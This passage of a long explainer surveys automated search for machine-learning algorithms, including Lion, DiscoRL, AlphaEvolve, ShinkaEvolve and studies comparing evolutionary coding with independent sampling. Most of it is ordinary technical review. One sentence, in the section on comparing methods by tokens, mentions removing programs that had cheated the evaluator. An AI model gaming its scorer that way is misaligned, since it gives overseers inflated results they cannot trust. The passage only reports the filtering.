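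When the task had ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 search runs calculated the learning rate from the average of the weight matrix, and none of the 30 control runs did. Real and colleagues write that they do not know why. Blind search can therefore produce something unexplained even in a program short enough to print on a page, although they could explain many of the other lines.

### Lion and the people who finished it

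*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used a similar method to look for a better optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the weights. The search started from AdamW, the usual choice for large models, and evolved its code using 45 mathematical functions. Each tournament compared two programs, so its result could provide at most one bit of information.

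A computer scored each candidate by training a small model with it, which took up to 20 minutes on one chip. A run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but had to evaluate only about a tenth of them, because the rest computed the same thing as an earlier program. The whole effort took about 3,000 chip-days. The starting point mattered a great deal, since the best of more than two million programs that Chen and colleagues drew at random was still much worse than AdamW. Evolution also beat a search that could only tune AdamW's constants, even when that search had four times as much computing power.

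After some point in a run, scores on the small models kept rising while performance on a model about 500 times larger got worse. Chen and colleagues therefore put promising programs through a series of larger tests before choosing one.

By then about 70% of the statements in a typical program did nothing. After software had stripped those out, the chosen program still had 12 statements. The important ones were these, where *g* is the gradient after two minor adjustments and *v* is a memory that carries over between steps:

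- *m* = 0.101*g* + 0.899*v*
- *v* = −0.109*g* + 1.109*m*
- update = *m* / √(*m*²)

People then simplified it by hand. The last line is a roundabout way to take the sign of *m*, which is +1 or −1. The two adjustments to the gradient, a clipping step and an arcsine, turned out to make no difference, so Chen and colleagues dropped them. They also dropped a hyperbolic cosine whose result the program overwrote before using it. The second line looks strange, but with the constants rounded to 0.9 and 1.1 it becomes −0.1*g* + 1.1(0.1*g* + 0.9*v*), which is 0.01*g* + 0.99*v*, an ordinary running average. They named what was left Lion:

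- *c* = 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*
- *w* ← *w* − η(sign(*c*) + λ*w*)
- *m* ← 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

Here *w* is a weight, η is the learning rate, λ sets a slight pull toward zero, and *m* is now the running average. The sign step moves every weight by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. Lion also uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per weight instead of two.

In one kind of image training, Lion reached the same accuracy as other optimizers with as little as a fifth of the computing. On some large language datasets, the difference between Lion and AdamW was not statistically significant. Google used Lion in its search advertising, and MosaicML trained its MPT-7B language model with it in 2023.

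This fits Byrnes's account well. The search began from the best human design and worked in a language that people had chosen for readability. Its output held a few hundred bits at most, and people finished the work. A later evolutionary search also produced an optimizer that uses signs, though it kept some parts of AdamW. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) presents this as convergent evidence that sign-based updates work, but its tests lasted only 500 training steps.

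People designed Muon, the optimizer that has since made more headway in large language models. Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced it in 2024. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and takes a running average *M* of the gradients. In the standard factorization *M* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, the diagonal entries of Σ measure how strongly *M* stretches space in different directions. Muon replaces them all with 1 and steps along *UV*ᵀ. This closely resembles what Lion does to individual weights, but Muon uses the matrix's structure, which Lion ignores. The Chinese company Moonshot trained its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a version of Muon in 2025, and its competitor Zhipu used Muon for GLM-4.5.

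One comparison is weak evidence, since adoption also depends on timing and luck. Muon also involved plenty of trial and error, much of it in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. But the people proposing changes had a mathematical idea of what a good step should look like, and they developed Muon without 3,000 chip-days of automated search.

### When a language model makes the proposals

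DiscoPOP, which Chris Lu and colleagues published in 2024, replaced random mutations with a language model. The aim was a better loss for training models on people's choices between pairs of answers. GPT-4 wrote a candidate loss as code, a computer trained a model with it and reported the score, and GPT-4 used the results so far to write another. Let *x* measure how far training has shifted the model toward the answer that people preferred. The winning loss was

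(1 − σ(*x*/τ)) · log(1 + e^(−*x*)) + σ(*x*/τ) · e^(−*x*),

where σ is a smooth switch from 0 to 1 and τ sets how sharp it is. The loss blends two familiar ones, the logistic and the exponential. Anyone in the field can read it.

*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further with POISE, a system that looks for variants of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models. In GRPO, a model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training favors the answers that score above the group's average. POISE prompts Gemini 3 Pro to propose a change, giving it the results of earlier variants, written reflections on why they succeeded or failed, and ideas from published papers. POISE then implements the change, checks that the code matches the idea, trains a small mathematics model with it, and tests the model on six sets of problems.

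POISE evaluated 64 algorithms, counting GRPO itself. The best variant raised the overall score from 47.8 to 52.5 and the share of problems solved on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 26.7% to 43.3%. Picking the best of 64 supplies only 6 bits of information, so nearly all of the design had to come from GRPO, the feedback Gemini could read, and what Gemini had learned in training.

The results are much more readable than evolved code. Each variant comes with a named mechanism, such as "analytic-variance scaling", which changes how training weighs rare correct answers. Xia and colleagues also draw general lessons, like keeping the signal for correctness separate from the signals for format and length.

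The gains are less certain. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the improvement there is from 8 solved to 13. Those five problems account for about 70% of the rise in the overall score. POISE also used the overall score to guide its search, and the best of 64 noisy scores will overstate how good that variant is. Xia and colleagues can say what each variant does, but it is harder to know whether that explains its score.

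### A learning rule made of 754,778 numbers

The best evidence against Byrnes is DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025. Its learning rule is a neural network, called the meta-network, rather than a formula (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*). The released version has 754,778 parameters, according to *disco-103*, Asystemoffields's conversion of it to other software.

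A game-playing agent in this system outputs the probabilities of its actions and an estimate of their value, as usual. It also outputs two lists of predictions with no assigned meaning. The meta-network takes in the agent's outputs, the rewards and whether the game ended over a short stretch of play, and produces targets for the action probabilities and the two lists. Training then adjusts the agent's weights to bring these outputs closer to the targets. The meta-network starts out random, so its targets are useless at first.

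To improve it, DeepMind trained many agents in parallel and calculated how a small change in the meta-network would have changed the agents, and through them their rewards. In symbols,

∇_η J ≈ E[(∇_η θ)(∇_θ J)],

where η stands for the meta-network's parameters, θ for an agent's, J for the reward and E for an average. This is gradient descent one level up. DiscoRL has no mutations, and no generations of rules compete, so it is not a blind search.

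The log₂ N bound doesn't apply, because every step gives a direction for all 754,778 parameters. At 32 bits each, the parameters take up about 24 million bits, compared with 104 bits for Co-Reyes and colleagues' loss function. DiscoRL also avoids most of the waiting that Byrnes expected. It calculates each step from a window of an agent's updates, so it can improve the rule long before the agent finishes learning.

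When Byrnes wrote, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had already described a complete update rule learned from toy problems. It reported only "non-trivial performance" on Atari games, so his remark about state-of-the-art results was fair in 2021, but DiscoRL has made it out of date. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), which summarizes the *Nature* results, a rule learned on 57 Atari games reached a typical score of 13.86 on them, where 1 is human level, and beat every published rule that people had designed. It also came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in NetHack, a game it had not trained on. A second rule, Disco103, was learned from 103 environments in 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's chip cores. It did about as well as the first on Atari and better on the other tests.

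People designed the agent's architecture, the value estimates, the way the agent moves toward its targets, and the procedure for training the meta-network. They also supplied the replay buffer, a store of past play from which the agent keeps learning. The search determined what else to predict and how to learn from those predictions. Everyone involved knew that the system was doing reinforcement learning, so this is not the scenario in which the makers have no idea what they have built. But the search did supply the central part of a learning algorithm, which counts against Byrnes's claim that automated methods only adjusted parameters in algorithms whose principles people understood.

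People understand that part only roughly. The unnamed predictions tend to spike before large rewards, and they carry information about how random the agent's later choices will be. The *Paper Notes* add that there is still no clear theory of what each signal represents. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, calls Disco103's update machinery "an uninspected black box" and studies it by interfering with it. The rule has a memory that builds up as an agent trains. With the memory intact, an agent could learn a simple ball-catching game when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from a thousandth to a thousand. When Luo reset the memory after every update, the agent no longer learned well from rewards smaller than normal.

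The same study shows how hard it is to separate the rule's effect from that of the rest of the training setup. After Luo reversed the controls in the game, agents with Disco103 recovered better than agents with DQN. Once both had replay buffers of the same size, DQN did slightly better. Luo and Li (2026) needed over 1,800 training and evaluation runs in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* to study how Disco103 behaves when a teammate is learning at the same time. People also run experiments on algorithms they designed themselves, but they can use the equations behind those algorithms to decide what to look for.

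Whether the rule performs better also depends on the setting. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) trained small agents for 4 million steps on six tasks, and DQN, which dates from 2013, beat Disco103 on four of them. On Breakout, DQN averaged 9.2 and Disco103 averaged 1.6. Disco103 won on Q*bert, by 874 to 409, and on Seaquest. The test put Disco103 at a disadvantage, because DeepMind had developed it with larger networks that learned from images over far more steps. Still, people who use DQN on a small problem have some idea why it should work there, whereas they have to test Disco103 to find out whether it does.

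DiscoRL therefore answers Byrnes's claim about the record and partly answers his claim about who does the designing. It doesn't support the fear of a return to blind search, because its rule, which is the one people understand least, was found using gradients. The blind searches, AutoML-Zero and Lion, produced short programs that people could mostly explain.

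## How do evolutionary coding systems work, and what have they improved?

An *evolutionary coding system* uses a language model to rewrite code, scores the results and builds on the best. DiscoPOP and POISE, in which a language model proposed new training methods, belong to this growing family. The best-known member is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 and has since used on its data centers, its chips and the training of its Gemini models.

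### One round of AlphaEvolve

A user starts with a working program and puts marker comments around the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. This first version can be crude, with functions that only return a constant. The user also writes the evaluator, a function that runs the program and returns one or more scores. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the process with a program that trains a network to classify images.

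Each round draws on a database of earlier programs and their scores. AlphaEvolve picks one program as the parent and others as inspiration. In the example, the parent is a small network with 86.2% accuracy, and an earlier program has 79.6%. AlphaEvolve puts both programs and their scores into a prompt, with an instruction to suggest an improvement based on expert knowledge of machine learning. The user can also include equations, research papers or hints.

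The language model outputs a short explanation and a list of edits, each giving a passage in the parent program and its replacement. In this example, the explanation is that a larger network could learn more complex features, so the edits double the number of residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them) from three to six. They also replace the Adam optimizer with AdamW to reduce overfitting. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the new program through the evaluator, and stores it with its scores for later rounds.

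Evaluating a program can take a lot of computation, so a user can set up increasingly difficult tests that eliminate weak programs early. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours evaluating a single program. AlphaEvolve runs many rounds at once and uses two Gemini models, a fast one that produces many proposals and a slower, stronger one that occasionally produces a better proposal.

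The *search loop* is the software that stores the language model's programs and their results, picks parents (the programs to build on) and prompts the model for new ones. If it always picked the best program so far, the population could soon become near-copies of one design. To avoid this, AlphaEvolve's database borrows from two older methods. MAP-Elites sorts programs by their features and keeps the best of each kind. The island model keeps several populations that evolve mostly separately.

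Novikov and colleagues describe the choice of parents only in outline. An open-source system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI has explicit rules, which Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) give in *ShinkaEvolve*. One rule ranks the programs by score and picks the program at rank *r* with probability proportional to *r*^(−α). With ten programs, the best one has a 10% chance of becoming the parent when α = 0, 34% when α = 1 and 65% when α = 2. Another rule gives each program the weight

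σ(λ(*F* − *F*₀)) · 1/(1 + *N*),

where *F* is its score, *F*₀ is the median score, σ is the same smooth switch as in DiscoPOP's loss, λ sets how sharp it is, and *N* is the number of offspring the program already has. A program with nine offspring therefore gets a tenth of the weight of an equally good program with none.

Small edits can add up to a large change. AlphaEvolve started from a standard gradient-based program that searches for ways to multiply two matrices with fewer multiplications. Over 15 successive mutations, the program gained a new optimizer, several kinds of random noise, and a penalty that pushes its numbers toward integers or half-integers. The evaluator rounded the numbers to test for an exact method. The evolved program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, which applies Volker Strassen's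 1969 algorithm twice, needs 49.

### What people supply

People choose the problem, write the first program and the evaluator, and decide which code may change. They also decide what kind of program to evolve. For a problem about arranging points, the program could list the points, build them from a rule, or search for a good arrangement within a time limit. Novikov and colleagues suspect that a rule works better when the best arrangement is highly symmetric, and that a search works better when it isn't.

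Experts often contribute more than this minimum. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve improved and advised on how to set them up. For some matrix sizes, adding human ideas to the starting program improved the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would steer it toward valid solutions. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells outside customers to start from code that already works correctly and needs only better performance.

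In the 2025 ICFP programming contest, for example, teams had 72 hours to write programs that mapped an unknown maze from ambiguous hints, using as few queries as possible. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve in Action* describes how one team put everything it knew about a maze into one logical formula. The team then used a SAT solver, a standard program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. The same maze can be written as a formula in many ways, and a poor choice can make even a simple maze too slow to solve.

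The team, called Unagi, had ShinkaEvolve rewrite the code that produced the formula, with running time as the score. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2026) report in *ShinkaEvolve*, an entry for an award in evolutionary computing, that 320 trials cost about $60. Solving time fell from 127 seconds to 13 for mazes of 24 rooms and from 2.86 seconds to 0.44 for mazes of 18 rooms. Mazes of 30 rooms became practical to solve. Unagi won the contest. People had the idea of using a SAT solver and wrote the first version, and the search then made one component up to ten times faster.

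### From a million samples to 150

AlphaEvolve builds on FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch evolved one short function inside a skeleton that people had written. Its prompt showed two earlier versions of the function in order of score, labeled v0 and v1, followed by an empty v2 for the language model to fill in. FunSearch kept its programs in separate populations, called islands. Every four hours, it cleared the weaker half of the islands and restarted each of them with a top program from a surviving island.

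FunSearch's main result concerned cap sets. A cap set is a set of points with no three in a line, chosen from a grid where each coordinate takes one of three values. The evolved function gave every point a priority, and the skeleton added points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, while the previous record was 496.

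Only 4 of 140 runs found it. At that rate, a 95% chance of at least one success would take about 100 runs. Other problems were easier, and on a related one, 60% of runs found a set of the largest possible size. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used on the order of a million samples from a fast, fairly small language model. They regarded the model as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with an occasional interesting idea, and didn't think it made much use of information about the problem.

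AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines of code in any programming language, whereas FunSearch edited 10 to 20 lines of Python. Its prompts contain much more information than FunSearch's, and it needs thousands of samples instead of millions. It also benefits from larger language models, which FunSearch did not. Novikov and colleagues tested parts of AlphaEvolve by removing them one at a time. Results got worse when they removed the stronger model, the background information in the prompt, or evolution (so that every prompt contained the same starting program).

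ShinkaEvolve reduces the number of samples further, mainly by using fewer on repeats and poor parents. Before testing a proposed program, it compares the code numerically with programs it already has. If the similarity is above a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful, and ShinkaEvolve can reject the program without testing it if not. It also uses several language models, and more often chooses those whose edits have recently improved on the parent program. Large improvements get disproportionate weight in this choice, which favors models that make bold changes. At intervals, a language model summarizes what has worked and adds its advice to later prompts.

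The standard test for comparing these systems is to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best total before AlphaEvolve was 2.634. AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586, and ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 with about 150 proposals. The reduction in proposals is far more impressive than the 0.00012 gain over AlphaEvolve.

ShinkaEvolve has also been used to improve AI training. Many large language models contain "experts", subnetworks of which only a few process each token, and a special loss keeps the model from sending every token to the same few. In 30 rounds, ShinkaEvolve added a term to a human-designed version of this loss. The term acts on under-specialized experts only when the choice of experts becomes too concentrated. In a larger follow-up test with a 2.7-billion-parameter model, Lange and colleagues found better accuracy across seven benchmarks.

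Even these efficient searches waste most of their trials. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve, with 100 rounds in each run. The best program typically descended from the starting program in six steps on mathematical tasks and four on contest programming. Most of the other rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program. The most common edit changed a numerical setting, although structural changes were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines that the language models added were identical to lines that an earlier edit in the same run had deleted.

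### A store of papers and an analysis step

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) adds two steps to the loop to make better use of each resource-intensive trial. Before each proposal, the system searches a store of notes from human research for those most relevant to the programs it is working from. After an experiment, a language model reads the full results and logs and writes a short report for later rounds. AlphaEvolve's basic loop mostly passes on programs and scores, and a score alone gives little idea of why a design failed.

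Xu and colleagues tested ASI-Evolve on circle packing with each part removed in turn. Without the store, the search started slowly but eventually found good designs. Removing the analysis let it start well, but it then stopped improving for a long time. ASI-Evolve's fastest run came close to the record in 17 rounds, although the systems it was compared with used different language models.

The main test was on linear attention, a substitute for the usual attention layers in a Transformer. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the text's length, while the compute for linear attention grows in proportion to the length. ASI-Evolve started from a human design called DeltaNet and about 150 notes drawn from 100 papers. It tried designs in models of about 20 million parameters and retested the promising ones at 340 million. Over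 1,773 rounds, 105 designs beat DeltaNet at the larger size.

Xu and colleagues then trained five of the 105 designs at 1.3 billion parameters. Their average scores on 16 benchmarks were 0.07 to 0.97 points above DeltaNet's 51.04. Mamba2, a strong human design, scored 0.34 points above DeltaNet. The best of the five beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the ten benchmarks that had guided the search, but by only 0.25 on the six that had not. The search probably found a real improvement, though most of the measured gain may not carry over to other tasks.

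Xu and colleagues also traced where the ideas came from. Of all the designs, 51.7% came from the human store, 38.2% from the system's own earlier experiments, and 10.1% were new. Among the 105 successful designs, the share from earlier experiments rose to 44.8% and the share of new ideas fell to 6.6%. By these figures, about 7% of the designs based on earlier experiments beat DeltaNet, compared with about 4% of the new ones.

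ASI-Evolve did better at cleaning training data. During that search, a language model graded samples of cleaned documents from 1 to 10, which is a much weaker test than a benchmark. Xu and colleagues then trained models of 3 billion parameters on the cleaned data. These averaged 44.13 on 18 benchmarks, compared with 40.17 for the original data and 42.42 for the best human-made dataset in the comparison. The system also looked for variants of GRPO, the algorithm that POISE set out to improve. Over 300 rounds, it found ten that beat GRPO in a small model, and three of them also brought significant improvements in a larger one.

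### Research ideas that a computer tests

The systems described so far edit code directly. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead had language models propose research ideas in plain English, from changes in settings to new architectures. A second language model call turned each idea into code, and a GPU cluster ran the experiment.

The models had two tasks. The first was to speed up the training of a small language model with 124 million parameters. This task comes from the public contest in which people developed much of Muon, and the measure is how long eight GPUs take to reach a set level of error. During the search, however, each idea got a fixed 25 minutes of training, and its score was one divided by the final error. The second task was to improve on GRPO in teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems.

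The search tested 80 ideas at a time on the first task and 50 on the second. All the ideas in the first batch were new. In half the prompts for the next batch, the language model saw ideas that had beaten the starting code and was told to propose variants that combined their strengths. In the other half, it saw a random sample of earlier ideas and was told to propose something completely different. Later batches relied more on combining ideas that had worked. The best results after ten or fewer rounds were as follows.

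| | Accuracy in mathematics | Time to reach the target error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics came from a student in a Stanford course that had assigned the same task. The search's best idea there was to simplify GRPO by dropping two of its safeguards against large updates, then tune the settings carefully. The search reached its best result in the second round and didn't improve on it. On the speed task, its best idea combined several architecture changes with tuning and an average of saved copies of the model. This nearly halved the time, but the contest's human record was more than nine times faster. Contestants had been building on one another's work since 2024, while the search had ten rounds. Si and colleagues used models from 2025,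 and much stronger ones have come out since. They didn't test whether the ideas also help larger models.

Si and colleagues then tried to improve the proposer by training Qwen3-30B, an open-weight language model, with reinforcement learning, using the outcome of each experiment as the reward. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the mathematics task, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the speed task. The best idea in each round did not improve on either task.

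The model had learned to propose safe changes. On the speed task, 51 of the first 128 proposals were one of two simple ideas, swapping one standard normalization layer for another or averaging saved copies of a model. By the end, 119 of 128 were. An idea whose code failed to run received no reward, and ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, so training favored short reasoning and easy changes. Raising the average score helps a search if the spread of scores stays the same, but this training raised it partly by reducing variety, so the search lost unusual proposals that might have produced a new best result.

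### What Google reports

AlphaEvolve's most valuable results for AI development are improvements to Google's own computing systems. One improved a kernel, a low-level routine written for a particular chip, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices' shapes and the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule for choosing the tile size, scoring each candidate by its running time on real chips. Google used half of the matrix shapes to guide the search and kept the other half for testing. Tile size affects the kernel's speed but not what it calculates, so a bad proposal couldn't introduce errors.

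The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had accounted for only about 5% of training time. The search also saved labor, because it took only days. Novikov and colleagues estimate that engineers usually need several months for such work, while Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives a figure of weeks.

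A second result was a rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centers. A machine can run out of memory while it still has processors free, which leaves the processors useless. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processing power that a job would need, and *m* the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine the score

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and the scheduler favors the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only when *c* = *m*, so the rule prefers machines on which the job would use up both resources evenly. If a job needs 20% of each, the score is −2.4. If it needs 10% of the processing power and 40% of the memory, the score is −4.75, although the two shares add up to only slightly more.

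Google tested the rule in a simulator, first on past workloads and then on recent ones that the search had not used. Google then introduced it everywhere and found that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The scheduler considers only machines that can run the job, so a poor score could waste capacity but not put a job on a machine without room for it.

There is less evidence on chip design. In 2025, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, and the chip designers confirmed the circuit still worked correctly. Software that Google runs later in the design process had independently found the same saving. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's post *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quoted its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of chips. The post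 doesn't describe the circuit or give a figure for what it saves.

By then, Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly in chip design. It had also taken two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache (a small, fast memory), work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That gain is much bigger than Google's 1%, perhaps because experts had already spent years optimizing Gemini's training.

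In all the cases Google describes in detail, a computer could measure the benefit, and either the design of the task or a separate check protected against wrong answers. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) finds that successes across the field are concentrated on problems with fast and reliable evaluation. It also points out that outsiders can't replicate AlphaEvolve's production results, because these depend on Google's private systems.

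A saving of 0.7% or 1% is worth a lot of money to a company with Google's computing bills, but it is tiny compared with the step between generations of models. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took more than 50 times as much computing to train as GPT-3. A fiftyfold improvement would take about 390 successive 1% reductions in training time.

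## Is the search still blind when a language model writes the proposals?

A language model can give a reason for each change it proposes, as in the AlphaEvolve example. If it makes the change for that reason and uses the result to choose the next one, the search is informed in much the way an engineer's work is. But the model may instead be sampling the kinds of code and explanation that were common in its training text, in which case the search improves only because the evaluator throws out the failures.

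Even a model that only samples is far from blind by Simonton's measure, which is the proposer's prior knowledge. Its training text includes a great deal of working code, so its guesses are much better than random edits. The dispute is over whether the model also learns from results during the search. If it only samples, the search would still fit Campbell's remark that a blind trial doesn't correct an earlier one.

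Researchers can test whether feedback helps the model by comparing the full search with best-of-N sampling, in which the model gets the same prompt every time and sees no results. If best-of-N sampling does as well with the same amount of compute, the model gained little from seeing how its earlier proposals had done.

### Independent draws against ShinkaEvolve

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran this test on ShinkaEvolve in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, using nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Risi works at Sakana AI, which built ShinkaEvolve, and one of the system's developers helped with the runs. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models and used the same prompts, which contained little expert advice.

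One baseline drew 2,000 programs independently and kept the best. The other, sequential conditioned sampling, drew 20 programs at a time. After the first batch, each prompt also included three programs from the previous batch with their results. It chose these at random from the programs that had run without errors, so it never favored the better ones. It restarted from scratch after every ten batches, six times in all. ShinkaEvolve ran for 500 to 800 rounds.

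All three methods found the same answer on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, ShinkaEvolve beat independent draws on five and lost on two, while it beat sequential sampling on three and lost on four. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the narrow wins are weak evidence of which method is better. But choosing the best of 2,000 programs supplies at most 11 bits of information, so nearly everything in the programs that matched ShinkaEvolve's must have come from Gemini and the prompt.

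Sequential sampling also beat independent draws on four problems and lost on two, although it produced only 1,200 programs. This is weak evidence that Gemini made some use of the earlier attempts, since nothing else in that method pushed the search toward better programs.

Both baselines also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming contest problems, with 50 programs per problem. In ten machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in six, but independent draws beat it in only two. First attempts at the competitions almost never ran without errors, so Gideoni and colleagues had to let both baselines debug their programs. The baselines therefore needed feedback on these tasks, at least in the form of error messages.

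A third kind of task shows how a search can go wrong when its scores are noisy. The goal was to design an agent, a program that makes up to ten calls to a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, to answer a question from the AIME mathematics competition. Each candidate design answered the 30 questions from 2024 three times. The search kept the highest-scoring design, which Gideoni and colleagues then tested on the 2025 questions.

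The designs from ShinkaEvolve, independent draws and an older system called ADAS all lost more than ten points of accuracy on the new questions. They did worse than a majority vote, which takes the model's most common answer from five or ten attempts at the same question and lost only about five points. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to half a point takes more than 60 repetitions. Three repetitions therefore leave a standard deviation of at least 2.2 points. At that level of noise, the luckiest of 50 equally good designs would score about five points too high, which is roughly the difference between the designs' loss and the vote's.

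When Gideoni and colleagues retested the top fifth of the designs with more repetitions before choosing one, independent draws produced a design about as good as a ten-way majority vote. Improving the evaluator helped more than replacing independent draws with ShinkaEvolve, whose design was no better than the one from independent draws when they retested both.

### Paying for both sides in tokens

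Papers on evolutionary coding usually compare methods by the number of proposals. This favors evolution, because its prompts contain the program to edit and often several others, while an independent draw needs only the task description. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports token use in 600 logged runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks, with GPT-5 mini as the proposer. An evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the system and the task, while an independent draw used 4,000 to 6,000. Each evolutionary proposal therefore used about as many tokens as six independent draws.

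Oved and colleagues then gave both sides the same number of tokens and removed programs that had cheated the evaluator. Evolution's lead was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and in one of those 12 it was slightly behind. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where evolution won by 23% to 28%. The goal in that problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible, and good arrangements come from a long series of small improvements. Independent draws also did badly on a version of it in the test by Gideoni and colleagues, finishing 6% behind ShinkaEvolve and 8% behind sequential sampling.

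A lead of a few percent can still matter. On circle packing, evolution beat independent draws by 1% to 4% on the same budget, while AlphaEvolve's celebrated improvement on the previous record was only 0.07%. The comparison also ended when the independent draws ran out. By then the draws had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, while the evolutionary runs were still getting better, so a larger budget would probably have widened the gap. Another study, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), found that even the ranking of evolutionary methods changes with the budget.

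### Taking away the scientific method

A loop can also require the model to reason explicitly about its results. Travis Smith, an independent researcher, built a system that made a language model follow the steps of the scientific method. The model had to state a hypothesis and predict a score before writing code, then reconcile the prediction with the result after the test. When progress stalled, a second agent suggested a different way of looking at the problem.

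The task was to find the short DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to. Smith (2026) reports in *The Little Scientist* that the search produced an algorithm that beat STREME, a standard tool, on 132 datasets. Its average score was 0.842 against STREME's 0.803, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Smith then ran a preregistered experiment to find out which steps were responsible.

The experiment compared ten versions of the system, each with ten runs, using the model GLM-4.7. Some versions left out one step, some changed the feedback, and others removed the whole procedure. Smith also collected 202 attempts in which a fresh agent wrote one program without seeing any earlier ones, and calculated the expected best score from 15 such attempts. The table gives the mean score of the best program after 15 tests for some versions.

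| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Minimal prompt, with only the last attempt shown | 0.890 |
| Without reconciliation | 0.854 |
| Best of 15 independent attempts | 0.846 |
| Without any of the scientific steps | 0.846 |
| Without predictions | 0.843 |
| Full version | 0.794 |

Seven of the ten versions failed to beat independent attempts that used the simpler of two prompts. Only the minimal version clearly beat independent attempts that used the full prompt. The full version did worse than independent attempts and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The fairest comparison is for the version without scientific steps, because Smith ran independent attempts with the same prompt. The loop made almost no difference there, scoring 0.8460 against 0.8455 for the independent attempts.

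The model was also poor at predicting how well its next program would score. In the five versions where it had to predict a range, the actual score fell inside that range between 32% and 61% of the time. When the model missed, it was usually too optimistic, and its predictions didn't improve during a run.

The full version's losses may have come from getting stuck near its starting idea. Its final scores had a correlation of 0.89 with its starting scores, so a run that began with a poor idea usually stayed poor, whereas making fifteen independent attempts gives fifteen chances to start with a good one.

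Smith concludes that automated research is "sampling, selection, and remixing". The evidence for such a general claim is thin because it comes from one author, one task and one model. With ten runs per version, the experiment could not reliably detect differences between versions below 0.063, so it could have missed a small benefit from a particular step. Results did influence the proposals in at least one case. When Smith replaced the detailed feedback with a single overall score in the version without scientific steps, that version's result fell from 0.846 to 0.811.

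The minimal version is the hardest to interpret. It clearly beat independent attempts, but those used different prompts, so the advantage may have come from its short prompt rather than from the search. The advantage also disappeared on 53 real datasets that the search had not used, where its best program scored 0.874 and the best independent attempt scored 0.876.

### Where building on results wins

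Other experiments show a large benefit from iteration. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, isolated the step of building on the best result so far. A language model revises a prompt or a short program after seeing four of its failures, usually with the correct answers. Some runs revise the original every time, so the revisions are close to independent draws, while other runs revise the best version so far. Yang and Shi registered their plans in advance and carried out 1,750 runs.

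In one task, the model had to write instructions for answering customers according to eight company policies that the original prompt did not mention. After seven proposals, accuracy on new cases was 98% when the model revised the best version so far, compared with 29% when it revised the original each time. In a task about date formats, the model scored 100% without feedback, so iteration could not improve the score. Across seven tasks, revising the best version raised accuracy by 24 points on average.

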